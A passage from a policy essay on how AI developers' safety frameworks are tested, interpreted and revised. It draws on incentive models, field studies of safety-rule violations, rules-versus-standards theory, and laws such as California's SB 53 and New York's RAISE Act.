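Expensive safeguards discourage testing under the first rule and encourage it under the second. Under the second rule, testing can be worthwhile even when tests are poor. If the safeguards cost 10, a test would still be worth its cost even if a harmless model had only a 1 in 50 chance of a clear negative result.

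Anthropic's old policy was much closer to the second rule, because by 2025 it required the stricter safeguards even for a model in the grey zone. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies also set testing schedules, so either company would have broken its own policy by skipping a test. The claim that binding thresholds lead companies to avoid tests is therefore much weaker when applied to these policies than to one that treats a model as safe when its risks are unknown.

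Removing the duty to install safeguards would do little to fix the bad case in the table either. If the safeguards cost 10 and the developer values the harm at 4, it won't install them voluntarily, so a positive result is useless to it. The developer would then lose 0.1 by testing instead of 1.3. A small extra benefit, such as scientific interest or public credit, could be enough to persuade it to test. The public would learn that the model was dangerous but would not get the safeguards.

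Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled a similar problem with ordinary products, where companies choose how much to learn about the risks of what they sell. In their model, a duty to disclose helps consumers use the information that companies already have. But it also leads companies to gather less information, because they can't stay silent about bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless.

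A capability threshold probably discourages voluntary testing more than a disclosure duty does, because under a threshold the company must act on a bad result as well as reveal it. Anthropic's new policy dropped the promise to pause but added a promise to publish its assessments in risk reports, which is a disclosure duty. Bad results therefore have milder consequences for the company than before, but they can still discourage testing. Liability would instead give the company a reason to test even when the safeguards are expensive, because it would raise the value the company places on preventing harm.

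### Pressure on how results are read

A company that must test can still benefit from how it interprets the result. In the model, calling a positive result negative saves the cost of the safeguards but gives up the benefit of averting harm. With *H* at 4, the developer loses 3 by doing this if the safeguards cost 1, and gains 6 if they cost 10. The incentive that could have led it to skip the test now affects the people who interpret it. Even without lying, they can put less effort into elicitation or give themselves the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous.

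Karnofsky describes a very similar situation as Anthropic approached the higher thresholds of its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought could be "extremely damaging" to Anthropic and bring little visible public benefit. His view corresponds to a very high *S* and a low *H* in the model. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, so a more accurate capability test would have addressed only part of the problem.

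He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His report of the pressure is good evidence that it existed, because it is awkward for his employer. But his testimony can't establish whether the pressure changed any decision, because people under pressure to reach a conclusion often find the arguments for it convincing and have trouble noticing when this has happened.

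Williams and Freund report that the same incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Because reaching higher thresholds would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached them, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. They also point out that keeping the pause and relying on the policy's escape clause would have created another bad incentive. Anthropic could have avoided a pause by arguing that its model added little to the risk from other companies' models, and it would have been tempted to argue this even when it wasn't true.

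Version 3.0 reduces the first incentive but doesn't remove the second. Anthropic may still justify a release partly by comparing its model with competitors' models, and a finding of high risk could still attract regulators and embarrass the company.

Outside review of the results is a more direct remedy, but Anthropic has promised it only in narrow circumstances. According to Williams and Freund, the policy requires an independent review only when Anthropic has significantly redacted its report and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Karnofsky says the company wants regular outside reviews as soon as possible. It hesitated to promise them, he says, because a reviewer would see sensitive information and could criticise the company with great authority, leaving it little recourse if the criticism was unfair. He admits the threshold for required review should ideally be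 somewhat lower.

If burdensome consequences discourage companies from declaring that they have crossed a threshold, companies should declare more readily when the consequences are lighter. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research is consistent with this. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0, crossing that threshold commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which is much less burdensome than a pause. But Anthropic's research had also accelerated by then, and the company had redefined the threshold, so the lighter consequences may not have influenced the announcement.

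By contrast, OpenAI rated Astra Critical despite the stricter requirements that came with the rating. But Astra's working attacks on hardened software would have been hard to dismiss. Pressure to avoid a high rating probably matters most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in biology and AI research.

Neither Karnofsky nor Williams and Freund describe a case in which a developer skipped a test to avoid a trigger, nor does Anthropic in its 2024 review of its own compliance. The closest lapses in that review were the late evaluations and the gaps in elicitation, and Anthropic gave no sign that either was meant to avoid a result.

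This is weak evidence that companies don't avoid tests, since a company that avoided them would be unlikely to say so. Outsiders are more likely to notice an avoided test if the policy sets a schedule. Anthropic had a three-day delay to report only because its policy set a deadline, which a promise to test "as often as needed" would not have done.

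## Field studies of unworkable safety procedures

Part of the third premise is that people ignore rules that don't fit their work. Researchers have studied this for decades on railways, on oil platforms and in nuclear plants, mostly by watching people work or asking them about the rules they break. They found many workers who bypass awkward rules. It is less clear that changing a rule makes people safer, and studies of two well-known disasters show how a series of reasonable-looking changes can make them less safe.

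### Four kinds of violation

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason distinguishes violations from errors. Someone who commits a violation breaks a rule on purpose, usually without meaning any harm.

A routine violation is a shortcut that has become a habit. Reason compares it to the muddy tracks people make across park grass because the official paths take longer. A situational violation happens when conditions at work make a rule very hard to follow. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an operator who improvises because the equipment named in the procedure isn't available.

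An optimising violation serves a personal goal such as excitement. Some ships' officers have sailed too close to other vessels to show off their skill, which contributed to several collisions. An exceptional violation is a response to a rare event. Reason describes two people inspecting an oil pipeline. One jumps into a pit and collapses from poisonous fumes. The other was trained to stay out and radio for help, but he jumps in too. This has happened several times, with fatal results.

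Rewriting the rules would do little to stop people who break them to show off or to rescue someone. The case for living documents mainly concerns situational violations that become routine. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 had not become a routine violation.

### How a short shackle created a habit

British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters, who joined railway wagons together, from staying between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. They had to wait until the wagons stopped, then get down between them and connect the shackle. But sometimes the shackle was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only for a moment as the wagons met. The only immediate way to do the job was to stand between the moving wagons. Reason writes that an unacceptable number of shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers.

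A shunter may have had little choice the first time they broke this rule. But people who break a rule out of necessity often find that breaking it also makes the work easier, and it becomes a habit. A longer shackle may then not be enough to fix the problem, because the shunter might stay between the wagons even when there is no need.

Supervisors can easily let this continue because the work gets done on time and usually nobody gets hurt. Reason lists things that rule-breakers tell themselves, including that managers will overlook it and that the company really wants them to break the rules. *When good workers ignore the rules*, a report on deliberate noncompliance, found that rule-breaking can also come to seem normal when colleagues don't correct each other.

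A violation often becomes fatal only when something else goes wrong. A railway shunter can stand between wagons many times without injury, but if he slips, he has no protection. Hudson and colleagues add that people who break a rule almost always assume that everyone else will follow the rules, so two small violations can combine to cause an accident.

British Rail supported a doctoral thesis on the problem, Free's *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents* (1994). In Lawton's *Not working to rule* (1998), a small questionnaire study, shunters' common reasons for breaking rules included time pressure, heavy workloads and that it was quicker. People also break workable rules for these reasons, so better rules would probably have prevented only some of the violations.

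British Rail amended the rule book every six months. Reason thinks rules often become unworkable through frequent amendment. After an accident, managers prohibit whatever the people involved were doing. Over the years, fewer actions are permitted, but the actions needed to do the job on time stay much the same. Hudson and colleagues also say that managers change procedures mostly in response to incidents, and that these changes almost always make the procedures more complicated. A living document can therefore become less workable with each revision if nobody checks the new text against the work.

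### Whether disregard spreads to sound rules

The case for revising safety frameworks is stronger if one bad rule, such as the shunters' rule about short shackles, leads people to disregard good ones as well. Reason says that clumsy procedures cause a lack of trust, which makes breaking rules more attractive. *When good workers ignore the rules* goes further and warns that rule-breaking can "metastasize throughout the organization". Both ideas are plausible, but Reason asserts the effect without measuring it, and the report warns only that rule-breaking can spread.

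Reason describes a survey of about 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, which suggests that workers can tell important rules from unimportant ones. Procedure use was about 80% for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30% for solving problems and 10% for maintenance. More than half of the operators and 51% of the managers used informal notes on how to do the work, known as "black books". One reason workers gave for ignoring the official procedures was that following them to the letter would prevent the job from getting done.

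Routine noncompliance was common at the plant, but people still said they used the procedures for most of the critical jobs. Contagion is still possible, since usage might have been even higher if procedures elsewhere had been better. The 30% figure for problem-solving also included safety-critical problems, which is worrying. But the survey gives little reason to think that one badly written commitment would ruin an entire safety policy.

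### What predicted rule-breaking offshore

In the most direct test of why people break rules, Hudson and colleagues studied 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea. Four factors together explained 64% of the variation in how much they broke the rules. Workers were more likely to break them if they expected to need to bend the rules to get the work done, felt skilled enough to manage without procedures, saw opportunities for shortcuts, or worked with poor planning.

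This partly supports the case for revision. Most violators had good intentions, and rules that didn't fit the work would explain why people expected to have to bend them. But people might also have expected this because they had often broken rules before. Better rules would also do little about overconfidence or bad planning.

Workers' opinions of the procedures were a poor predictor of problems, which is the most awkward result for the argument. Hudson and colleagues suggest two explanations. The procedures on these platforms were generally good, so there may have been too little variation to matter. People who break a rule every day may also no longer notice that they are breaking it, so they don't report a problem. Either explanation could be true, but in both cases asking staff whether a rule works is a bad way to decide whether to change it.

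In the same study, a model based on supervision and punishment explained only 20% of the variation, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. These results are weak evidence against enforcement elsewhere, because the study took place at Shell companies, which Hudson and colleagues say had already largely solved these problems, so more effort would not help much. More supervision may add little where there is already a lot, and still help greatly where there is almost none. Frontier AI developers are closer to the second case, since most of their promises are voluntary and they judge their own compliance.

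Other studies also find that violations have several causes. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* used observation and interviews to study 23 consultant anaesthetists. Their violations depended on the rule, the situation, and the anaesthetists themselves, both as individuals and as members of a profession.

A bad rule can also do harm because people obey it. Reason attributes nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to bad procedures, including ones that were out of date, impossible to understand or missing. According to Hudson and colleagues, most procedure problems in the American nuclear industry come from people following incorrect procedures rather than ignoring correct ones. For instance, workers told to "open and close the valve" as a quick check might leave it closed when the writer meant them to reopen it. When the Piper Alpha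 oil platform caught fire in 1988, most of the people who gathered in the accommodation area, as the emergency procedure required, died there.

This is a good argument for revising frameworks even when everyone follows them. An AI developer that keeps running a required test after its models have outgrown it may learn very little from the results, even if it follows its framework perfectly.

### Two nuclear plants with different ways to change a procedure

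*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 and contrasts two views of safety rules. On one view, rules are fixed limits imposed by managers, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. On the other, rules are local and changeable, and knowing how to adapt them to varied conditions is part of a worker's expertise. Hale and Borys draw on both views to propose a system for managing rules, centred on monitoring and adaptation.

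*Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) shows how two plants made detailed rules usable in practice. Bourrier studied the plants, which she calls A1 and A2, in 1992 and 1993 as part of a larger project covering four plants in France and the United States. She focused on scheduled outages, when a plant stops producing power so that workers can refuel and repair it. During an outage, workers must complete hundreds of tasks quickly and follow written procedures word for word, even though no procedure can anticipate everything.

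At A1, neither workers nor foremen could change a procedure themselves. Only a group of engineers could, and the engineer and the foreman both had to sign any change. There were as many of these engineers as foremen, and during outages they worked from the foremen's offices, so crews usually got a decision very quickly.

At A2, foremen wrote the changes themselves, together with their crews. If a change affected equipment important for safety, a committee of senior managers from departments such as engineering, nuclear safety and quality assurance had to approve it first. The committee met every morning, and more often if necessary. Bourrier watched it work and found that the managers paid limited attention to technical details and cared much more about how the foreman and crew had established that the change was necessary.

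Workers at both plants complied with the rules. Bourrier says that A2 wanted fast approval partly to stop workers from working around the procedures when they expected delays to threaten their schedules. She had seen workers do this at a French plant. This supports the idea that slow revision encourages violations, but the evidence is thin because the comparison with the French plant appears only in a note and Bourrier does not report how long approvals took at any plant. She also describes a French plant with an impressive safety record where workers informally filled gaps in the procedures and managers tacitly accepted it.

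At A2, revision and enforcement worked together, although the fifth premise compares one with the other. One of the plant's mechanics told Bourrier that anyone who failed to follow a procedure was "in big trouble", so most of the time they had to change it. The threat of punishment gave crews a reason to request a revision instead of ignoring the rule, and the quick committee made this practical.

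A1 handled hard-to-follow rules differently, by spending more on following them. Its planning centre employed almost 100 people, compared with 37 at A2. A1 prepared for each outage for eighteen months and froze the schedule four months before the start. After that, managers strongly discouraged even good new ideas, because the schedule was a hard-won agreement among many groups and one change could reopen the rest. Opponents of revising AI frameworks could fairly cite A1 as evidence that an organisation can keep rigid commitments if it pays for the staff and preparation they require.

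### Changes that looked reasonable at the time

The main evidence against easy revision comes from organisations that relaxed their own standards in small steps. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the best-known case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas burned through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

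The design of the space shuttle's boosters assumed that hot gas would not damage their O-rings, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They ran tests and calculations, concluded that the seals could tolerate considerably more damage, and approved further flights. When later flights came back with worse damage, they analysed it again and widened the range they considered acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting because of the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged their evidence.

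Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. In her account, NASA's managers mostly followed the rules. Engineers presented the damage at formal reviews, gave technical reasons for accepting it, and got the required approvals. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule.

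The Challenger case is especially relevant to living documents. NASA already had much of what defenders of revision ask for, such as expert analysis, written reasons and several layers of review. It revised its criteria as it gained experience, but its engineers gave too much weight to earlier flights that had returned safely despite damaged seals.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines the April 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A written order required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered it, but the helicopters regularly went in first. Over time, the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers who monitored the airspace had developed habits that suited their own daily work. On the day of the accident, each group relied on the others to do things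 those groups had stopped doing.

Snook called this practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Nobody decided to abandon the system, and most of the individual adjustments were sensible. Defenders of revision can cite this case too, because some of the original rules did not suit routine operations, and with an official revision, every group would at least have known what the others were doing. But the case shows why people who find a rule inconvenient may be poor judges of whether it is needed, since it may protect someone else.

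Both books study disasters, which makes it hard to know how often gradual relaxation ends badly. Organisations adjust their criteria all the time, and researchers never study most of those adjustments. In *The eyes and ears of the railway*, Fisher and Chung (2025) note that much earlier research focuses on failures of safety culture rather than the less visible practices behind good safety records. Research on successful organisations has a similar problem. According to Bourrier (2011), the group that developed the idea of "high reliability organizations" decided in advance which organisations were reliable and then studied those. Neither kind of research shows what fraction of revisions improve safety.

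### Repairing a rule or ratifying a breach

British Rail could have made the rule workable by fitting a longer shackle or by finding a way to compress the buffers with nobody between them. Changing the rule to allow shunters to stand between moving wagons would have matched what they were already doing, but left them in the same danger.

The distinction is harder to see when the danger is uncertain. It helps to know who wanted the change, who approved it and what evidence they had to present.

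| | Nuclear plant A2 | Shuttle booster seals | Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The foreman, with the crew | Engineers responsible for the boosters | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who approves it | Senior managers from several departments, if it affects safety equipment | NASA managers, after several reviews | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
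| What they must show | How they established that the change was necessary | That the seals could tolerate the damage | No specific evidence |
| When approval comes | Before the work departs from the procedure | After the damage has appeared | Before the new text takes effect |

NASA's example shows that several layers of approval are not enough if all the reviewers accept the same weak evidence. A good record so far is particularly weak evidence about rare disasters. People who request a change should have to show that the new rule protects as well as the old one, or that the hazard the old one addressed is less dangerous than its writers believed. It is not enough to show that they have done the same thing several times without incident.

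Approval should also come from someone who doesn't benefit from the change. A2's quality inspectors were ordinary technicians, but during their week as inspectors they reported to the plant's head of quality control instead of their usual foreman. A1 usually hired inspectors from outside. Both plants also had to satisfy a national regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anthropic's board is more independent than its chief executive, but the company it oversees could still lose a great deal of money from a delay.

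A revision proposed just as a company is about to miss the old requirement deserves more suspicion than one proposed when the company has no immediate need for relief. It may still be right, since that is often when people discover that a requirement makes no sense. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated those safeguards, so that change is hard to classify.

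### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Most of the workers in these studies did not write the rules they broke. A British Rail shunter with a short shackle could break the rule or delay the train, but he could not amend the rule book. An AI developer's leaders are more like NASA's managers in this respect, because they can amend their framework whenever they want. They therefore have less reason to break an unworkable commitment routinely, and more opportunity to rewrite one that is merely inconvenient.

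People might also be more committed to a rule if they wrote it. Hale, Borys and Adams report in *Safety regulation* that companies often treat rules imposed from outside as "not invented here" and follow only the letter of them. A developer can't make that complaint about its own framework, but most of the staff who run the tests or secure the model weights can, because they did not write it. The research on workers is therefore more relevant to them than to the company as a whole.

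Shunters coupled wagons constantly, so a shortcut could quickly become automatic. A developer decides only a few times a year whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is too rarely for such a habit to form. But normalisation of deviance needs far fewer repetitions. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th mission, and engineers had found damaged seals on only some of the earlier ones. A developer that relaxes its criteria slightly with each new model could take a similar number of steps within a few years.

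AI developers also get less feedback on their mistakes than British Rail or NASA did. British Rail could count the shunters who died each year, and NASA's engineers could examine physical damage after a bad flight. But a developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model may see no sign of its mistake for a long time. Even with feedback, people can misjudge risks. NASA's engineers misjudged the damage they examined, and *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an ethnography of road maintenance, describes some risks that people underestimate although the outcomes are known.

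"Unworkable" can also mean different things. Nobody could connect a short shackle from a safe position once the wagons had stopped. Anthropic could have complied with its old policy by pausing, but considered the drawbacks too great. Most of the violations in the field studies fall between these cases, because workers could have followed the rules if managers had given them more time or staff. The studies show that people under such pressure often break rules, but not that the rule should change rather than the pressure.

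The field studies are therefore most useful for everyday procedures inside an AI company, such as controlling access to model weights or exempting customers from filters. Staff repeat these tasks often, under time pressure, with rules that other people wrote. They could plausibly stop following an unworkable procedure within months, and a quick official way to change it, like A2's morning committee, would probably help. The Challenger case is a closer comparison for the few large decisions about thresholds and pauses. It suggests making changes harder to approve when the only new evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

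## Rules and standards under uncertainty

The fifth premise is that revising a flawed commitment works better than enforcing it. Lawyers and economists have long studied a related choice, between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Lawmakers who set the limit decide beforehand what counts as too fast, while the ban leaves drivers to judge for themselves and a court to decide afterwards whether they were right.

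### How many decisions a rule must govern

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares the two by cost. A rule usually costs more to write because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard costs more to apply because the people who follow and enforce it have to work out what it requires in each case. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how many decisions it will govern.

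Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to draft and 6 each time. For ten decisions, the rule costs 110 and the standard 80. At sixteen decisions both cost 116, and after that the rule is cheaper. But if knowledge changes so fast that the drafters must rewrite the rule, at full cost, after every ten decisions, the rule never becomes cheaper. Each ten decisions then cost 110 under the rule, while the standard costs 80 for the first ten and 60 for each ten after that.

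This gives defenders of revision a good reason not to write detailed rules too early, but the result depends on how much a rewrite costs. The rule saves 5 on each decision, or 50 over ten, so it can still cost less than the standard overall if each rewrite costs less than 50. If a rewrite costs 40, the rule has cost 310 after fifty decisions and the standard 320. An organisation that can revise its rules cheaply, like the nuclear plant with a committee that met every morning, can reasonably have more of them.

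An AI developer decides only a few times a year whether a model has crossed a threshold. At four decisions a year, the rule in the example would need four years to break even, but Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy after thirteen months and the second after sixteen. Customer requests for exemptions from the filters could easily come every week, and a rule for those would break even in about four months. A rule also breaks even sooner if several companies share it. If five developers each made four threshold decisions a year under the same rule, they would reach the sixteen decisions needed to break even within the first year. This favours putting detailed rules in laws or industry standards, although a shared rule is usually slower to change.

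Kaplow also distinguishes when to settle a requirement from how detailed to make it. A rule can be simple, and applying a standard can involve weighing many details. When Anthropic complained that fixed lists of controls were too rigid, it could have meant that the lists were too long or that it had to write them too early. Its 2024 suggestion, to list the controls only shortly before relying on them, addressed the timing and kept the detail.

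Uncertainty favours a standard over a rule only if the people who apply the standard will know more than the people who could have written the rule. This was true in hacking, because by 2026 OpenAI could watch a model attack real software. In biology, a standard would have let Anthropic postpone the decision until it had a specific model to assess, but the evidence was still ambiguous by then.

### Mistakes and lenient readings

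The example so far leaves out the consequences of mistakes. Rules produce mistakes because they cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. People applying a standard can avoid some of these mistakes, but they also make others, especially if they benefit from a particular answer.

Suppose each mistake costs 40. The rule gives the wrong answer in 10% of decisions, which adds 4 to the average cost of a decision. An impartial reader of the standard is wrong 5% of the time, which adds 2. A reader who gains from leniency is wrong 25% of the time, which adds 10. The table shows the total cost of ten decisions, assuming the drafters still have to rewrite the rule at full cost after every ten.

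| | First ten decisions | Each later ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, rewritten each time | 150 | 150 |
| Standard, impartial reader | 100 | 80 |
| Standard, lenient reader | 180 | 160 |

The standard is much cheaper if its reader is impartial, but the rule is cheaper if the reader is lenient, even though the rule goes out of date after ten decisions. In the long run, the rule is the better choice if the lenient reader would be wrong more than 22.5% of the time. Nobody has measured how often AI developers misread their own standards, so the example can't show which is better for a real framework. It does show that the better choice can depend on who applies the standard, even when everyone agrees the rules will soon be obsolete.

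Developers also face different costs from everyone else. A company that ignored the harm its mistakes did to others would count only the costs of drafting and application. These are 80 under the standard and 110 under the rule, so the company would prefer the standard however badly it expected to apply it. A company's preference for flexibility is therefore weak evidence that flexibility is best for the public.

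Rules can go wrong in this way too, although they give a biased reader less leeway than standards do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky warns that people who have to implement a safeguard that seems unreasonable to them may work hard to satisfy the letter of the requirement and neglect its purpose.

A larger difficulty is that a company can rewrite its own rules. Under a voluntary framework, one company writes, follows and applies the rules, whereas ordinary law divides these roles among legislators, the people bound by the law and the courts. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the old policy had stated the conditions for a pause very clearly, and that the possibility of changing them was a separate matter. Another commenter answered that the policy had never made clear when Anthropic would actually pause, because that depended mostly on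 whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, and they could change the policy if they didn't. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages but reserves the right to change its privacy policy, then does so and shares the messages.

Hubinger is right about the text, but anyone predicting what Anthropic will do also needs to know how hard the rule is to change. If the company's leaders could change it effortlessly, it would give no more protection than their judgement. The rewrite took about a year, so the old policy was somewhere between a rule and a standard.

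### Testing intervals

A promise to test every three months is a rule, and a promise to test as often as needed is a standard. The first policies contained both. Finding the right interval for a rule is hard because it requires knowing how quickly models gain dangerous abilities. A company can easily write a rule by guessing the interval, but that rule is more likely to be wrong.

A rule that requires testing every three months may demand too many tests of a model that has hardly changed, and too few when models improve quickly. A standard that requires testing "often enough" would cover both cases if the company applied it well, but outsiders can spot a missed deadline more easily than a failure to test often enough.

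A framework can combine a rule with a standard by setting a maximum interval between tests and also requiring an earlier test when there are signs of rapid change. The fixed limit requires a test even if the company never sees such signs, and the broader duty covers changes the drafters didn't expect. The main drawback is that some tests will be unnecessary, but this is a modest burden as long as each test takes fairly few resources.

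### Lists of safeguards and argued cases

The same choice arises with safeguards. A policy can list the measures a company must take, or require it to make a convincing case that the risk is low. Karnofsky thinks lists make sense mainly where people understand fairly well what should be on them. He considers this at least moderately true of the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already has in place. For more capable models, he thinks a policy can usefully specify much less in advance.

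Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry therefore rely on argued cases. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Developers could choose their methods but would have to cover certain topics and show that the risks were low. He expects the recommendations to become more specific as people learn more.

This is a sensible use of a standard, and the comparison with medicines shows that it needs an outside judge. A drug company makes the case for its own drug, but the agency decides whether the case is good enough. Karnofsky proposes a system that governments would enforce. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the company usually both makes the case and judges it, which is the arrangement most open to lenient readings.

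Karnofsky calls it "fair as far as it goes" to object that vague and flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. He answers that AI changes quickly, so a binding commitment can hold a company to something no longer good for safety. He now thinks good binding commitments are harder to write than he once believed, and that policies many people find frustratingly vague can have a large effect "in the right context".

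In one of Karnofsky's examples, Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered changing a filter or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged but did not rule out changes that would increase risk. Courts create a similar constraint when they publish their reasons for applying a standard, because each decision makes it harder to treat the next case differently. A company that publishes its reasoning can build up similar precedents, provided that outsiders read them and can see enough of the evidence.

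The approach depends heavily on the people involved. Karnofsky accepts that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish risk reports and a roadmap, but its text doesn't ensure their quality. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on those with poor ones. He doesn't think anyone yet understands the risks well enough to write a policy that would improve a company where nobody cared about safety. He may be right, but people want rules most for companies like that.

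Karnofsky also wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. In Kaplow's terms, he wants a standard for amendments, while his critics want something closer to a rule. His approach works better if readers can tell good changes from bad ones, which is difficult when much of the evidence is confidential. A presumption against loosening would block some good changes, but a company could overcome that presumption by showing its evidence.

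### Starting with principles and adding rules

Regulators face this choice as well. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) treats it as a matter of degree. A regulator can require developers to make their systems safe, prescribe an exact testing protocol, or choose something in between. Specific rules are easier to enforce and more predictable for companies, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles are suitable when the regulator doesn't yet know which behaviour would best achieve its aim.

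They assess nine safety practices separately, including capability thresholds, model evaluations and the security of model weights. For each one, they ask how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. Judging each practice separately is more useful than a general preference for rules or principles, since people may know how to protect a server long before they know how to test a model for dangerous goals.

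Schuett and co-authors advise starting with broad principles and making the requirements more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions are very close to the first premise of the living-document argument. But they also want regulators to supervise closely how developers apply the principles, and to urgently build the expertise to do so. Someone who accepts their reasons for flexibility therefore has reason to want this supervision too, which the first company frameworks didn't have.

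### Revision planned in advance

Rules in ordinary regulation often fail because nobody updates them. Wansley (2016) points out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* that an agency's analysis can at best fit a rule to the facts when the agency issues it. Scientists then learn more and technology gets cheaper, but the agency may leave the rule unchanged because it has other priorities, little incentive to act or pressure from the companies it regulates. AI developers have a different problem, because they can change their own rules whenever it suits them. Planned reviews could help with both problems by making agencies act and giving companies fewer excuses to change their rules at a convenient moment.

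McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that routinely update their rules. They define planned adaptation as a programme both revising its rules when relevant knowledge appears and taking steps to produce that knowledge. They found five such programmes and called the practice rare, according to the summary in IRGC's *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2015). The examples include air pollution, airplane safety and drug safety.

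A fixed review date can help, as air pollution regulation shows. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often finished late, but because there is a deadline, people can ask why. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while a separate agency writes the rules, so the investigators don't have to defend rules they wrote themselves.

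Developers promised to revise their safety frameworks as they learned more, but mostly didn't say what they would try to find out, by when, or how the answer would change the text. Anthropic came closest when it promised to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. For its biology threshold, it could have announced a laboratory trial with a set number of participants and stated beforehand which results would raise or lower the threshold. That would have made it much harder to move the threshold to suit the result.

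Such a plan must also specify what happens if the result is ambiguous, as the results of the real trials were. It could keep the stricter safeguards until better evidence arrives, as Anthropic's old policy did. Scheduled reviews can also be too far apart for AI. A five-year review would not yet have covered any version of any framework, so a plan for AI developers needs to bring the review forward after events such as an accident or a sudden gain in ability.

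### How the law provides for revision

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts some of these ideas into law. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, and how they will update the framework, with any criteria that trigger an update.

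The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is looser than Anthropic's policy, which requires publication by the day a change takes effect. The bill doesn't define a material change, so the developer has to interpret a standard to know whether it must publish. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement in 2025, it called the change minor, and another company might call a similar change minor under the law.

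California law doesn't restrict whether a developer tightens or loosens its framework. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and no official has to approve a change or find the justification convincing. A company could replace a duty to halt training with a duty to publish a report, explain why, and still meet the law's requirements for revisions. The law is therefore compatible with both the modest claim for revision and the strong one.

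The law makes a developer's promise enforceable for as long as the promise stays in its framework, since the attorney general can seek a penalty for violations. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to remove difficult ones or never make them. A developer can also put its more ambitious promises in another document. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for its legal duties, so the legal duty to justify changes may not cover its Preparedness Framework.

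New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

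The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duties to review the framework yearly and justify material changes within 30 days. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also created an office that can write more detailed regulations. From 2028, the office must report every year and include any changes it recommends to the law. This is fairly close to Schuett and co-authors' proposal to start with broad duties and let a regulator add rules as it learns.

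The European Union is more specific about when a review is due. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer to assess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that its compliance with the framework is at risk. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one, a material change in how it develops models, and safeguards that are becoming less effective.

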